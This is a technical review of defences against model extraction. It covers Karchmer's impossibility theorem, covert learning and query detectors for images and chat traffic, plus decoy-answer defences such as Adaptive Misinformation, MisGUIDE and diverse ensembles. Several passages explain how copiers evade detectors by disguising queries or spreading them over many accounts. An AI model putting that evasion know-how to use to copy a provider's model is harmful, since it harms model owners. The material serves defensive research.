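In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) studied whether watching queries can supply enough evidence of copying for a mathematical guarantee. An "observational" defence tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. It is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients and prevents them from reverse engineering the model.

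A defence with both properties could make a model provably secure. The copier would have to send queries that look like a benign client's, which in the simplest case are random examples. Some models are easy to learn by choosing the inputs but are thought to be too hard for any practical computer to learn from random examples alone. If so, the copier would fail to learn these models.

Karchmer's main theorem concerns an important class of models, those that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute. A decision tree is a branching series of simple questions about the input, and polynomial size means that the tree doesn't grow explosively as the input gets longer. For these models, no efficient observational defence can be sound and also meet a basic form of completeness, unless a standard assumption in cryptography is false.

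The assumption is that a problem called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) is hard. The problem is to find a secret string of bits, such as 101, from a set of records. Each record contains a random string, such as 110, and is marked "odd" or "even" according to the number of positions where both strings have a 1. Here only the first position matches, so the record is marked "odd". With enough correct records, anyone can find the secret by solving linear equations. If a random fraction of the records are marked wrongly, no known method finds a long secret efficiently. Karchmer needs a strong version of the assumption, called subexponential hardness, in which the problem stays hard even for algorithms given much more than polynomial time.

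The theorem builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which presents methods for learning from queries that an observer can't interpret. The learner disguises its chosen queries with masks made from the LPN problem, then uses secret information to interpret the answers. To any efficient observer, the exchange looks like a collection of random examples.

The argument for the theorem is that a complete defence must let through a benign client who sends random examples. It must also let through a covert copier almost as often, because an efficient test that separated the two would break the LPN assumption. But the covert copier learns the model, so the defence isn't sound.

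The theorem matters only when random examples aren't enough to copy the model. Otherwise, the copier doesn't need to disguise any queries, and Shafran and colleagues' simpler argument already applies.

### What the theorem leaves open

Under the threshold rule, switching can be worthwhile even if the detector misses half the copiers, and most copiers may never attempt anything like covert learning. But the detector can't distinguish a perfectly disguised copier from a genuine user. In the million-account example, it would flag both at the same 0.1% rate. If all 100 copiers used the disguise, p would stay at one in 10,000 even for flagged accounts, and switching would be worthwhile only if B were at least 9,999 times C.

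Copiers of commercial models may not be able to achieve this disguise. Canetti and Karchmer's constructions for decision trees use inputs that are uniformly random strings of bits. Karchmer extended the method to other inputs whose features are independent, but only for functions that depend on very few of those features. The pixels in a photograph depend heavily on one another, as do the words in a question. Random pixels look like static, which a vehicle classifier's detector could easily flag. So the theorem doesn't prove that detectors for photographs or ordinary text must fail.

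The disguise also adds to a copier's costs. "Efficient" in these proofs covers any number of queries that grows polynomially, and some of those numbers would cost more than a copier could afford. A defence that forced copiers to send 100 times as many queries would fail Karchmer's definition of soundness but could still protect a business.

In the mathematics experiment described above, the best campaign that evaded every detector gained 4.4 points, much less than the 15.9 from 10,000 undisguised queries. The 4.4-point gain amounts to only about 18 problems out of 400, so its size is uncertain. Still, the copier learned something while evading detection, though less than it did without hiding.

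*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) describes three query detectors for language models. All three use only the submitted queries, so they resemble the defences in Karchmer's model. Owners can also use evidence that the model doesn't cover, such as payment details, identity checks and links between accounts. The theorem gives them a good reason to collect such evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence will be reliable.

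Canetti and Karchmer's work also bears on whether a silent switch can stay hidden. They considered an intermediary who both reads the queries and changes the answers, as a substitute model does. In their "verifiable" version, the learner already has some examples with answers it trusts. It mixes test queries with learning queries so that the intermediary can't tell them apart. If the intermediary changes many answers, the learner will probably catch it on a test query.

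The learner is guaranteed either to get a good model or to detect the changes and stop. The owner still succeeds if the copier stops, but under these assumptions the owner can't keep misleading the copier, as silent switching is supposed to do, so the result is closer to an ordinary block. A genuine user switched by mistake would usually have no trusted answers to test against, so the switch may stay hidden only from genuine users.

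### When copiers and genuine users look alike

Without a working detector, the owner has to treat all users the same. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) examined a defence that failed against ordinary learning from passively collected examples, and concluded that there may be "no free lunch", meaning that an owner might have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction.

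Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) put this trade-off into a statistical framework called Model Privacy. Its "utility loss" is the average difference between the answers that a genuine user receives and the protected model's real answers. Its "privacy level" is the clone's expected error when the copier uses the best available method and the protected model is the hardest one for that method to copy. In symbols, it is

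min over attacks of [ max over protected models of (expected error of the clone) ]

The owner sets a maximum utility loss U, then looks for the defence with the highest privacy level. Wang and colleagues compare this with designing a statistical test, where the designer fixes the false positive rate and then tries to catch as many true cases as possible. Most of their theorems assume that copiers and genuine users draw their queries from the same distribution.

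One theorem concerns a copier who predicts each new value by averaging the answers to nearby queries. Suppose the protected model is a smooth function of two inputs, the copier has 10,000 answers, and the owner accepts a squared error of 0.04 in the answers to genuine users. Ignoring constant factors, the theorem gives these errors for the clone:

- at most 0.0001 with no defence
- 0.002 with independent random noise in each answer
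- 0.04 with the same offset added to every answer.

The independent errors average out, as they did with the perturbed labels earlier. The theorem also shows that no defence can do better than order U against this copier, so in this setting the owner can harm the clone only about as much as it harms the customers.

For two-class labels, if the owner flips each label at random with any fixed probability below one half, the clone's error shrinks at the same rate as with no defence. Moving the boundary between the classes by a constant amount instead leaves a lasting error of about U. This favours a fixed substitute model over fresh random errors, because a fixed model always makes the same mistake on the same input.

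An owner who knows the copier's learning method can sometimes do better than the one-for-one exchange, harming the clone more than the answers. Wang and colleagues designed a defence called Order Disguise against copiers who fit polynomial curves. It adds errors that make a simple curve look like a more complicated one, so the copier chooses the wrong kind of curve and gets poor predictions. In a simulation with a quadratic curve, it was the only one of five defences that harmed the clone more than the answers. But it calculates the errors from the whole set of queries, and an online service usually must answer each query as it arrives. Wang and colleagues leave the best defence for queries sent in sequence as an open problem.

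They also tested a detector of toxic comments trained on more than 100,000 examples. Without a defence, 1,000 answers were enough to train a clone with 85% accuracy. Adaptive Misinformation, Kariyappa's blending method, gave limited protection, especially when the copier's comments resembled the original training data. Wang and colleagues' own method, Misleading Shift, pushed every answer towards the most common class among the queries, so the clone assigned almost every comment to that class. A genuine moderator whose queries were mostly harmless comments would also get answers shifted towards "harmless", and could miss the few toxic comments they were paying to find.

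A working detector greatly improves the trade-off. Suppose a substitute's answers have an average loss of 0.20. If everyone gets the substitute, genuine users lose 0.20 on average and the clone's error is about the same. If the detector wrongly switches only 0.1% of genuine users, their average loss falls to 0.0002, while a copier switched from the start still gets answers with the full 0.20 loss. The genuine users' loss falls entirely on the wrongly flagged customers, about a thousand in a million, each losing 0.20 on average.

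## Experiments on detecting copiers from their queries

The million-account example assumed a detector that catches 95% of copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine users. Some published detectors have done at least this well in tests, but mainly on easy tasks, such as telling handwritten digits from computer-generated images. On small photographs, one recent detector had to flag 44% of genuine queries to catch 95% of a copier's.

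Some detectors judge each query by itself, so opening more accounts doesn't weaken them. Others judge an account's history.

### Judging a single query

Adaptive Misinformation uses the simplest single-query test, which checks the protected model's top probability. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *SAME* that classifiers can be very confident about kinds of images they have never seen. Their detector instead measures how well another network can rebuild the image.

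That network is a masked autoencoder. During training it receives images with parts hidden, compresses what remains into a short list of numbers, and learns to reconstruct the whole image from those numbers. Xie and colleagues trained it only on the protected model's training images. It should therefore reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an out-of-distribution query.

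Reconstruction error alone misses copiers who start with a few real training images and alter each one slightly, because the autoencoder rebuilds those images well too. To catch them, Xie and colleagues added an auxiliary model, a second classifier trained on rebuilt images. The protected model classifies the original image and the auxiliary model classifies the rebuilt one. The two answers usually agree on an ordinary image but tend to differ on an altered one. The detector combines the two errors, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

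score = α × reconstruction error + (1 − α) × difference between the two answers

Suppose α is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. An ordinary photograph of a truck might have errors of 0.1 and 0.1, for a score of 0.1. A picture of a house number might have errors of 0.8 and 0.1, for a score of 0.45, and a slightly altered photograph of a truck might have errors of 0.1 and 0.7, for a score of 0.40. The detector flags the last two.

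Xie and colleagues tested the detector on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the copier's queries and measured how many genuine queries it flagged. The copier sent 1,000 queries to the MNIST classifier and 6,000 to the CIFAR-10 classifier.

| What the copier sends | Genuine queries flagged, digits | Genuine queries flagged, photographs |
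|---|---|---|
| Images from a similar public dataset | 1.3% | 44.0% |
| Altered versions of 200 real images | 27.4% | 56.7% |
| Images from a generator program | 0.0% | 12.5% |

Larger query budgets changed these rates by less than five percentage points. On photographs, the rates are far too high to justify switching users to a decoy. Two older methods did worse against the copier with similar public images, flagging 61% and 73% of genuine photographs. Both also need a set of unrelated images for training, and SAME doesn't. For the same copier, the paper's text gives a 92.5% chance that SAME scores a random copying query higher than a random genuine one, but its table gives 84.0%.

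In another test on photographs, 1% of the queries came from a copier. To catch 95% of those, the detector had to flag 61.2% of the genuine queries. Out of 10,000 queries, it would flag 95 from the copier and about 6,060 from genuine users, so only 1.5% of the flagged queries would be the copier's.

Xie and colleagues tried refusing to answer flagged queries and making the user's computer solve a puzzle first, with harder puzzles for higher scores. They didn't switch flagged queries to a substitute model. The puzzle suits a detector with many false positives better than a substitute would, because a wrongly flagged user still gets the real answer after a delay.

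### Judging the distances between an account's queries

*PRADA* (2018) was an early detector that used an account's query history. It compares those queries with one another, so it doesn't need a description of normal inputs. For each new image, it finds the distance to the nearest earlier image that the protected model put in the same class. Among natural images, these distances should roughly follow a bell curve. But a copier who makes new images by altering old ones by a fixed amount produces many equal distances, which show up as a spike.

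Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check of how closely numbers fit a bell curve. PRADA flags the account if the result, which lies between 0 and 1, falls below a threshold.

The experiments used classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs. With a threshold of 0.96, PRADA flagged two attacks on the digit classifier after 120 and 130 queries, and a third after 5,560. It raised no false alarms. It usually flagged copiers soon after they switched from real images to synthetic ones.

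Switching an account at query 130 can still leave the copier with a fairly good clone. The strongest copier of the digit classifier began with 100 real images, and a clone trained on those answers alone had 82.9% agreement with the protected model. After 102,400 queries, agreement was 97.9%.

On traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 gave no false positives but missed one of the four attacks. A threshold of 0.90 gave a false positive rate of 0.6% and still missed that attack. *PRADA* counts false positives per block of 50 queries, and each simulated genuine user sent 120 blocks. If false positives were independent, a genuine user would have about a 51% chance of at least one at the 0.90 threshold.

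Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught all four attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. But this rate excludes one group of simulated users, self-driving cars that send 30 pictures of the same sign as they approach it. Consecutive pictures of one sign are much more alike than pictures of different signs, so the distances don't follow a bell curve, and PRADA raised many false alarms at this threshold. According to the paper, PRADA may not be reliable for every service.

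PRADA also does poorly against copiers who send ordinary images from another dataset, because the distances between those images look natural. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a copier who queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With the threshold set to flag 5% of genuine queries, PRADA missed 95.5% of the copying queries, about as many as flagging 5% of queries at random would miss.

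### Comparing an account with the training data

Mei and colleagues' own detector compares an account's recent queries with the training data, class by class. It uses the protected model's features, the list of numbers the model computes from an image before it assigns the image a class. For each class, the owner stores the average features of the training images and their covariance, which measures how the features vary together. The average and covariance define a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions.

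The detector keeps the features of an account's last 16 or 32 queries and groups them by predicted class. It then measures how far each group's distribution is from the stored one. With a single feature, the formula is:

distance = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose the feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 for cars in the training data. The model classified 12 of an account's last 16 queries as cars, and for these the feature has an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. Their distance from the training cars is (7 − 5)² + (2 − 1)² = 5. If the model classified the other four as trucks, and their distance from the training trucks is 1, the account's score is the weighted average, 12/16 × 5 + 4/16 × 1 = 4.

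Judging queries together reduces the effect of one strange photograph on a genuine user's score. It can also expose a copier's image that would look normal alone. Comparing classes separately protects users with narrow interests, such as a garage that sends only images of vans. When Mei and colleagues compared all the classes at once, the detector did badly on genuine users who sent images from only a few classes.

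The detector added less than 5 milliseconds per query and needs only about 64 kilobytes to store 64 queries for one account. The owner fills a new account's window with training images so that the detector doesn't classify the account based on one or two queries. This protects new customers but also gives each new account used for copying some real answers.

The next table gives the share of copying queries that each detector missed when its threshold flagged 5% of genuine queries.

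| Protected model's images | Copier's images | Top probability | PRADA | D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 5.3% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 95.5% | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.1% | 70.2% | 4.8% |
| Flowers | Indoor scenes | 51.2% | 17.7% | 0.0% |

Mei and colleagues call these figures "false positive rates" because, in their paper, a positive is a genuine user. The false positive rate in the usual sense was 5% throughout. At that rate, at most 0.2% of the accounts flagged in the million-account example would belong to copiers. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that a stricter threshold would still catch most of the copying, but the paper doesn't give the detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

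D-ADD answers a flagged query with a random label or random probabilities. It recalculates the score with each query, so an account gets real answers again once its recent queries look normal. In the main experiments, Mei and colleagues chose the threshold based on how much accuracy the service could lose on ordinary test images.

On CIFAR-10, a copier who sent CIFAR-100 images trained a clone with 87.1% accuracy with no defence and 12.4% against D-ADD, where random guessing would get 10%. Adaptive Misinformation reduced the clone's accuracy only to 77.2%. D-ADD also held clones to about 10% when the copier used generated images, including in an attack that needed only labels.

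The service's accuracy didn't change on three of the five datasets. It fell by 0.28 percentage points on digits and 0.37 on CIFAR-100, although the paper's text says the worst loss was below 0.1%. The loss is much larger for a wrongly flagged user, who gets random answers. On a ten-class service, about nine in ten of those answers would be wrong. The detector works separately from the response, so an owner could keep the detector and send flagged queries to a default model instead of answering them at random.

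### Genuine users with unfamiliar data

A garage with an old camera may send dark, grainy photographs to a classifier trained on sharp ones. Its pictures are genuine, but their features differ from those of the training data, so a detector like D-ADD is especially likely to flag the garage by mistake. Mei and colleagues try to prevent this by moving each query's features towards the centres of the classes that the model thinks likely:

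adjusted features = (1 − α) × original features + α × weighted average of the class centres

The weights are the model's probabilities for each class, and α controls how far the feature value moves towards the weighted average of the class centres. Suppose there is one feature, the class centres are 4 for cars, 10 for trucks and 16 for carrots, and α is 0.5. The garage's dark photograph of a car has a feature value of 5, and the model gives probabilities of 0.95 for car and 0.05 for truck. The weighted average is 4.3, so the value moves from 5 to 4.65, closer to the centre for cars.

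A copier's picture of a house number has a feature value of 7, and the model's prediction is uncertain, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The weighted average is 7.6 and the adjusted value is 7.3, slightly further from the centre for cars. The adjustment therefore separates the two users, but only because the model classified the garage's photograph with high confidence. It would separate them less well if the photograph were so dark that the prediction was uncertain, and it would make a copier harder to detect if the model classified the copier's images with high confidence.

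On CIFAR-100, with 5% of genuine queries flagged, the adjustment reduced the share of missed copying queries from over 30% to under 5%. Mei and colleagues also simulated genuine users with unfamiliar data. For the digit classifier, these users sent digits from USPS, a set with smaller and noisier images. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, they sent photographs of the same kinds of objects from STL-10, another collection. Some users sent images from only three classes. D-ADD missed between 2.0% and 5.8% of copying queries in these tests.

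These results are encouraging, but each test used a threshold that flagged 5% of that group of users. In practice, an owner would have to set one threshold, probably using familiar data, before knowing which customers would send grainy photographs. Mei and colleagues don't report how many of the USPS or STL-10 users' queries would be flagged at the threshold they used to protect the service.

In all three image papers, the genuine users' queries are random selections from labelled datasets, except for PRADA's images of approaching cars. No genuine user changes projects or tests the service with strange images before buying it. The images are mostly tiny, and the copiers use only a few methods. In the D-ADD tests, the copier's images usually show different things from the genuine users', such as clothes instead of digits. Mei and colleagues assume that copiers have little data of the right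 kind, so their results provide little evidence about copiers who have plenty.

### Detectors for language-model traffic

Detectors built for images can fail badly on text. Zhao and colleagues credit PRADA and a related detector, SEAT, with catching attacks that send many structured queries. But in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied PRADA's original method to text and found that it flagged 51.6% of genuine users and 49.0% of copiers. SEAT, which looks for pairs of similar images, flagged 14.3% of genuine users and 15.0% of copiers.

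Liu and colleagues instead compare a batch of 1,500 queries with past genuine traffic. An existing language model converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, which is

similarity within the batch + similarity within past traffic − 2 × similarity between them

where each term is an average over pairs of queries. Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 in past traffic. For an ordinary batch, all three similarities are about 0.30, so the result is about zero. A copier's questions might resemble one another more (0.50) and past traffic less (0.25), which gives 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.30. The owner sets the threshold by comparing batches of past genuine traffic with one another, so the detector needs no examples of copying.

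Liu and colleagues tested 14 pairings of copying and genuine queries. The detector flagged 0.3% of genuine batches and every batch that came entirely from a copier. It also flagged every batch in which a quarter of the queries were the copier's, 93.7% of batches in which a tenth were, and 59.0% of batches in which a twentieth were.

Batch size hardly mattered when the copier sent at least half of the queries, and the detector caught nearly all of these batches even when they held only 100 queries. Larger batches helped much more when the copier's share was smaller. In tests on five of the pairings, with 5% of queries coming from the copier, the detector caught 74.4% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of batches of 100.

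The false positive rate could be higher in a real service. Most of the genuine queries came from benchmark datasets, such as film reviews and news stories, and the detector had learned what was normal from other queries in the same dataset. Real customers have very different interests from one another, and a law firm's queries might differ from average traffic as much as a copier's do.

The past traffic must also be free of copying. When Liu and colleagues replaced 1% of it with copying queries, the false positive rate didn't change, but the detector caught only about half as many of the most diluted batches. At 5%, the detector flagged 62.7% of genuine batches because traffic without copying now looked abnormal.

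Dai and Dong's Knowledge Trap uses a much simpler score for each session. The score starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.15 if the query has at least eight tokens, by up to 0.15 for words such as "define" and "explain", and by up to 0.35 as the session gets longer. The system flags a session when its score passes 0.6. If the owner expects copiers to send 1,000 queries, a session of long "explain" questions would be flagged at its 143rd query. A medical student revising for an exam could easily send such a session. Flagging the student would do little harm in Knowledge Trap, which only adds a sentence about an obscure topic to the answers. But the score would be weak evidence for switching someone to a decoy.

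### Tests on real chat traffic

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* reports a harder test, using real conversations from WildChat, a public log of chatbot use. The experiments added 50 copying accounts to each week's users, and each copying account sent about as many queries as an ordinary one. Detectors that judged accounts separately caught the copying in at most 1% of weeks.

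Liu and colleagues' method did better: in 60% of weeks, it caught copiers who sent mathematics questions. But it raised a false alarm in 11.6% of weeks without copying, although its threshold was meant to allow 1%. The paper's own detector looks for a group of accounts that concentrate on the same topics, and compares it with the most distinctive groups in past weeks. It caught the mathematics campaign in 93% of weeks and a programming campaign in 62%, and raised false alarms in 0.7% of weeks. But it caught only 1% of campaigns that used a broad mixture of questions.

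False alarm rates this low are hard to establish. Another version of the detector raised no false alarms in 960 samples of traffic, but the samples came from only 24 weeks, and those from the same week share users and topics. The result would suggest a rate below about 0.3% if the samples were independent, but if each week counts as one sample, it rules out only rates above about 12%.

The detector also can't distinguish copying from honest testing. When three or ten genuine accounts worked through a standard mathematics test, it raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as for copiers. A company comparing models before buying one might run such a test. If the provider silently switched its accounts, the company would record the substitute's score as the real model's.

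When the detector caught a copying campaign, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to copiers, so switching those accounts to the substitute model would harm few genuine users. But it flagged only 12% to 31% of the copying accounts, and the rest would keep getting real answers. It also worked only when copiers made up a large share of the accounts. When the share was 2.5% or less, none of the detectors combined a low false alarm rate with a useful detection rate. Fifty copying accounts among 100,000 would be a share of 0.05%.

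The timing of queries can help find the rest of the accounts in a campaign. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, studied programs that share work among many accounts. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending another query. Individual accounts start and stop, but the total number of queries in progress stays close to eight. With 40 independent users, the total would vary much more.

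Starting with a fifth of a campaign's accounts, Khilar used timing to rank all other accounts on the service by how likely they were to belong to the campaign. After no more than 20 minutes of traffic, a random campaign account ranked above a random outsider 92% to 100% of the time for several ways of dividing the work among accounts. But a company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same pattern. If a provider wrongly flagged a few of the company's accounts, this method could lead it to switch the rest to the substitute model as well.

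## Experiments on answering flagged queries from another model

To learn how good a clone will be once flagged queries get different answers, researchers have to train clones on those answers, because a detector's error rates don't measure this. An early test of this kind involved Adaptive Misinformation, a defense Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi developed in 2019 that answers unfamiliar images with a decoy model trained to be wrong.

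### How Adaptive Misinformation handles a query

The detector compares the protected model's top probability with a threshold, τ. To make the model less confident about unfamiliar images, the owner also trains it to give every class equal probability on a second set of unrelated images. With three classes, each target probability is one third, which is far below any sensible threshold. Adding this step to a finished model requires training it further.

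The substitute, called the misinformation model, trains on the same labelled images as the protected model but with a reversed loss:

ordinary loss = −log(probability given to the correct class)

reversed loss = −log(1 − probability given to the correct class)

When the misinformation model is shown a photograph of a car, its loss is 2.30 if it gives "car" a probability of 0.90 and 0.11 if it gives "car" a probability of 0.10. Training therefore pushes the correct class's probability towards zero, but the loss does not determine which wrong class the model predicts instead.

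The handler blends the two models' outputs with the formula given earlier, in which α is the substitute's share of the answer. The top probability determines α:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν × (top probability − τ)))

The number ν controls how sharply α rises as the top probability falls below τ. Kariyappa set it to 1,000 in every experiment.

Suppose τ is 0.75. A genuine user sends a clear photograph of a car, and the protected model gives probabilities of 0.90 for car, 0.09 for truck and 0.01 for carrot. The top probability is 0.15 above the threshold, so the exponent is 150 and α is less than 10⁻⁶⁵. The user gets the protected model's answer unchanged. A copier sends a picture of a house number, and the protected model gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 for the same three classes. The top probability is 0.25 below the threshold, so the exponent is −250 and α is almost exactly 1. The copier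 gets the misinformation model's answer, perhaps 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70.

The formula is a blend, but it works as a hard switch for nearly all queries because the weight α rises from 1% to 99% as the top probability falls from about 0.755 to 0.745. A gentler slope would affect everyone. For example, with ν at 10, the clear photograph of the car would get an α of 0.18, so almost a fifth of the answer would be misinformation.

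Wrongly flagging a genuine user does more harm here than in a system that answers at random, because a random answer is occasionally right. For example, a genuine user might send a badly lit photograph of a car, and the protected model might give "car" a probability of 0.70. The protected model would have been right, but the user gets an answer from the substitute model, which has learned to avoid "car" for photographs of cars.

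The published version of the paper adds that such defences don't suit customers who rely on the model's confidence, as Kariyappa acknowledges. For example, an insurer might have staff check every photograph that the classifier labels with less than 80% confidence. If the misinformation model gives a photograph the wrong label with 80% confidence or more, staff won't check it.

### How good the clones were

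The 2019 experiments tested the defense against two attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and 17 kinds of flower. In KnockoffNets, the copier sends the protected model 50,000 images from another dataset. For example, the CIFAR-10 classifier receives CIFAR-100 photographs. In Jacobian-based augmentation, the copier starts with 150 images of the kind the protected model classifies and trains a first clone. It then alters each image slightly, in a direction calculated from the clone's errors, and asks the protected model to label the altered copy. If every round doubles the set, it reaches 9,600 images after six rounds.

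The tests favoured the attacker in some ways. The clones had the same architecture as the protected models, and the clones of the photograph and flower classifiers started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

The best-known result comes from the flower classifier. Against KnockoffNets, Adaptive Misinformation limited the clone to 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under an older defence, Prediction Poisoning. The service was about 91% accurate with either defence and 98.2% accurate without one, so each defence made about one in 14 answers to genuine users wrong. The Adaptive Misinformation paper also claims that its defence can reduce accuracy for genuine users by less than half a percentage point and lower clone accuracy by up to 40%, but those figures are for a more lenient threshold.

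The same group later retested Adaptive Misinformation at a lenient setting in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021), comparing it with a new defence, the diverse ensemble explained below. They matched the two defences on accuracy for genuine users, which the ensemble reduced by less than half a percentage point. The table gives the accuracy of clones made with KnockoffNets.

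| Protected model's images | Copier's images | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | Diverse ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 90.2% | 83.5% | 51.3% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 34.8% | 27.5% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.4% | 77.2% | 68.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 53.0% | 51.0% | 41.2% |
| Flowers | Indoor scenes | 69.9% | 27.2% | 30.2% |

Adaptive Misinformation lowered the accuracy of the flower classifier's clone by 43 points, but that of the CIFAR-10 clone by only eight and the CIFAR-100 clone by two. At this setting, it did little to stop an attacker who had broadly similar photographs.

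The flower result may also overstate how well the detector works. In the 2019 experiments, the unrelated images used to train the flower classifier were indoor scenes, and the copier in the 2021 test also sent indoor scenes. If the retest kept that training set, the detector had already been trained on the kind of image the copier sent.

Jacobian-based augmentation produced weaker clones than KnockoffNets in the 2019 experiments. Adaptive Misinformation did about as well as, or slightly better than, Prediction Poisoning against a copier who used only the top label.

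### Why noisy answers reveal more than unrelated ones

Prediction Poisoning also uses a weighted average, but for every query it mixes the protected model's answer with a distribution calculated to disrupt a clone's training. As the noise increased in the 2019 tests, the service's accuracy fell to 0%, while clones of the digit and flower classifiers were still close to 50% accurate.

A clone can be better than the answers it learned from. For example, suppose the protected model gives every photograph of a car probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the defence gives the noise half the weight. The noise is all on "truck" for half the photographs and all on "carrot" for the other half.

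| | Car | Truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with noise on "truck" | 0.450 | 0.545 | 0.005 |
| Answer with noise on "carrot" | 0.450 | 0.045 | 0.505 |
| Average | 0.450 | 0.295 | 0.255 |

Every answer has the wrong top label, so a genuine user never sees the correct one, "car". But a clone that can't predict the direction of the noise learns the average of the answers, in which "car" ranks first.

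The misinformation model avoids this because its answers to flagged queries contain almost nothing of the protected model's output. Kariyappa measured the difference with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets with no overlap:

distance = √(1 − sum over classes of √(true probability × returned probability))

For the photograph of the car, the noisy answer with "carrot" on top is 0.48 away from the true answer, while a misinformation answer with probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 is 0.69 away. The misinformation answers were also further from the true answers than the noisy ones were on the copier's actual queries to the digit classifier, where the service was 92% accurate under both defences.

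The low clone accuracy on flowers is better evidence that the misinformation answers didn't help the copier than their distance from the truth is, because a decoy with regular errors can be far from the truth and still easy to correct.

Lee and colleagues' deceptive perturbations, which leave the top label unchanged, were only marginally better than no defence in the same experiments.

### Randomising only some of the flagged answers

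Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, tried to reduce the harm to genuine users by giving some flagged queries the real answer. Their handler picks a random number for each flagged query and returns random output if the number is at most p. They recommend setting p to 0.7, so that about 70% of flagged queries get random answers and the rest go to the protected model. (The printed algorithm draws the number from a normal distribution, which would randomise about 76% of flagged answers at this setting and half of them at p = 0. The text, however, describes p = 0 as leaving every answer correct.)

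The detector is a vision transformer, a type of image network that Gurve and colleagues took ready-trained and adapted to the protected model's training images. It turns each image into 1,024 numbers and finds the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the class varies. For a single number, the squared distance is:

((value − class average) / class standard deviation)²

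A value of 7 has a squared distance of 4 from a class with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, but a squared distance of only 1 from a class with the same average and a standard deviation of 2. The handler flags an image that is too far from every class.

The copiers in the main tests had no suitable images and used generator programs to make them. These are the results for CIFAR-10.

| | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | MisGUIDE |
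|---|---|---|---|
| Clone accuracy, DFME attack | 88.4% | 14.0% | 22.5% |
| Clone accuracy, DisGUIDE attack with probabilities | 94.2% | 13.4% | 24.3% |
| Clone accuracy, DisGUIDE attack with labels only | 87.5% | 22.6% | 27.3% |
| Service accuracy for genuine users | 95.5% | 77.2% | 91.8% |

Gurve and colleagues present this as a better balance because the clones are only slightly more accurate and genuine users lose far less. But the table includes Adaptive Misinformation at only one, very strict setting. Each false positive can add at most one error, so the detector must have flagged at least 18% of the genuine photographs to cause the 18.3-point loss. A more lenient threshold would have reduced this loss without changing the design. By the same reasoning, MisGUIDE must have flagged at least 6%, because flagging a photograph has at most a 63% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong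 one.

The detector, an adapted transformer, is also a more accurate classifier than the model it protects. Its accuracy is 98.1% on CIFAR-10, against 95.5% for the protected model, and 93.3% on CIFAR-100, against 77.5%. An owner with that transformer would presumably want to sell access to it instead, and would then need another way to protect it.

The low clone accuracy is somewhat surprising, because even if the detector caught every query from a copier, about 30% would still get the protected model's answer, and random errors should largely average out in training. Generator attacks may be unusually fragile because they use each answer to decide what image to make next, so random answers could spoil the search for useful images as well as the labels. That wouldn't explain why four attacks with ready-made images in the same paper produced clones with only 13.6% to 17.5% accuracy, while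 the service's accuracy stayed at 93.8%. Having another group repeat that test would be worthwhile.

### Spreading queries over models that disagree

Kariyappa and colleagues' diverse ensemble from 2021 consists of five models trained together to give correct answers on ordinary images and to disagree on unrelated ones. The defense sends each query to only one of the five and doesn't flag any users.

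Training measures disagreement by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of probabilities. If one model gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for a picture of a house number, and another gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, their similarity is 0.26. If both give the first list, it is 1. The loss mainly penalises the most similar pair among the five models, so it stays high if any two agree, even when the others differ.

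A secret rule uses the output of a small network to choose which model answers each query. The owner trains this network on an unrelated task, such as reading house numbers, and it might label a photograph of a pickup truck "7". The label is meaningless, but it usually stays the same if someone crops or brightens the photograph slightly, so the altered version goes to the same model.

A genuine user who sends ordinary photographs hardly notices the routing, because all five models label those photographs the same way. An attacker who sends two similar images of house numbers might get "car" for one and "carrot" for the other. A clone trained on such contradictory labels learns little about real cars.

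In the earlier table, the ensemble did better than Adaptive Misinformation on every dataset except flowers. The service's accuracy fell from 94.83% to 94.35% on CIFAR-10 and changed by less than a tenth of a point on the other four datasets. When the copier saw only labels, the ensemble reduced the CIFAR-10 clone's accuracy from 73.6% to 55.0%. Most of the protection comes from training the models to disagree, since five ordinary models with the same routing hardly helped, leaving the clone at 84.3% accuracy when the copier saw probabilities.

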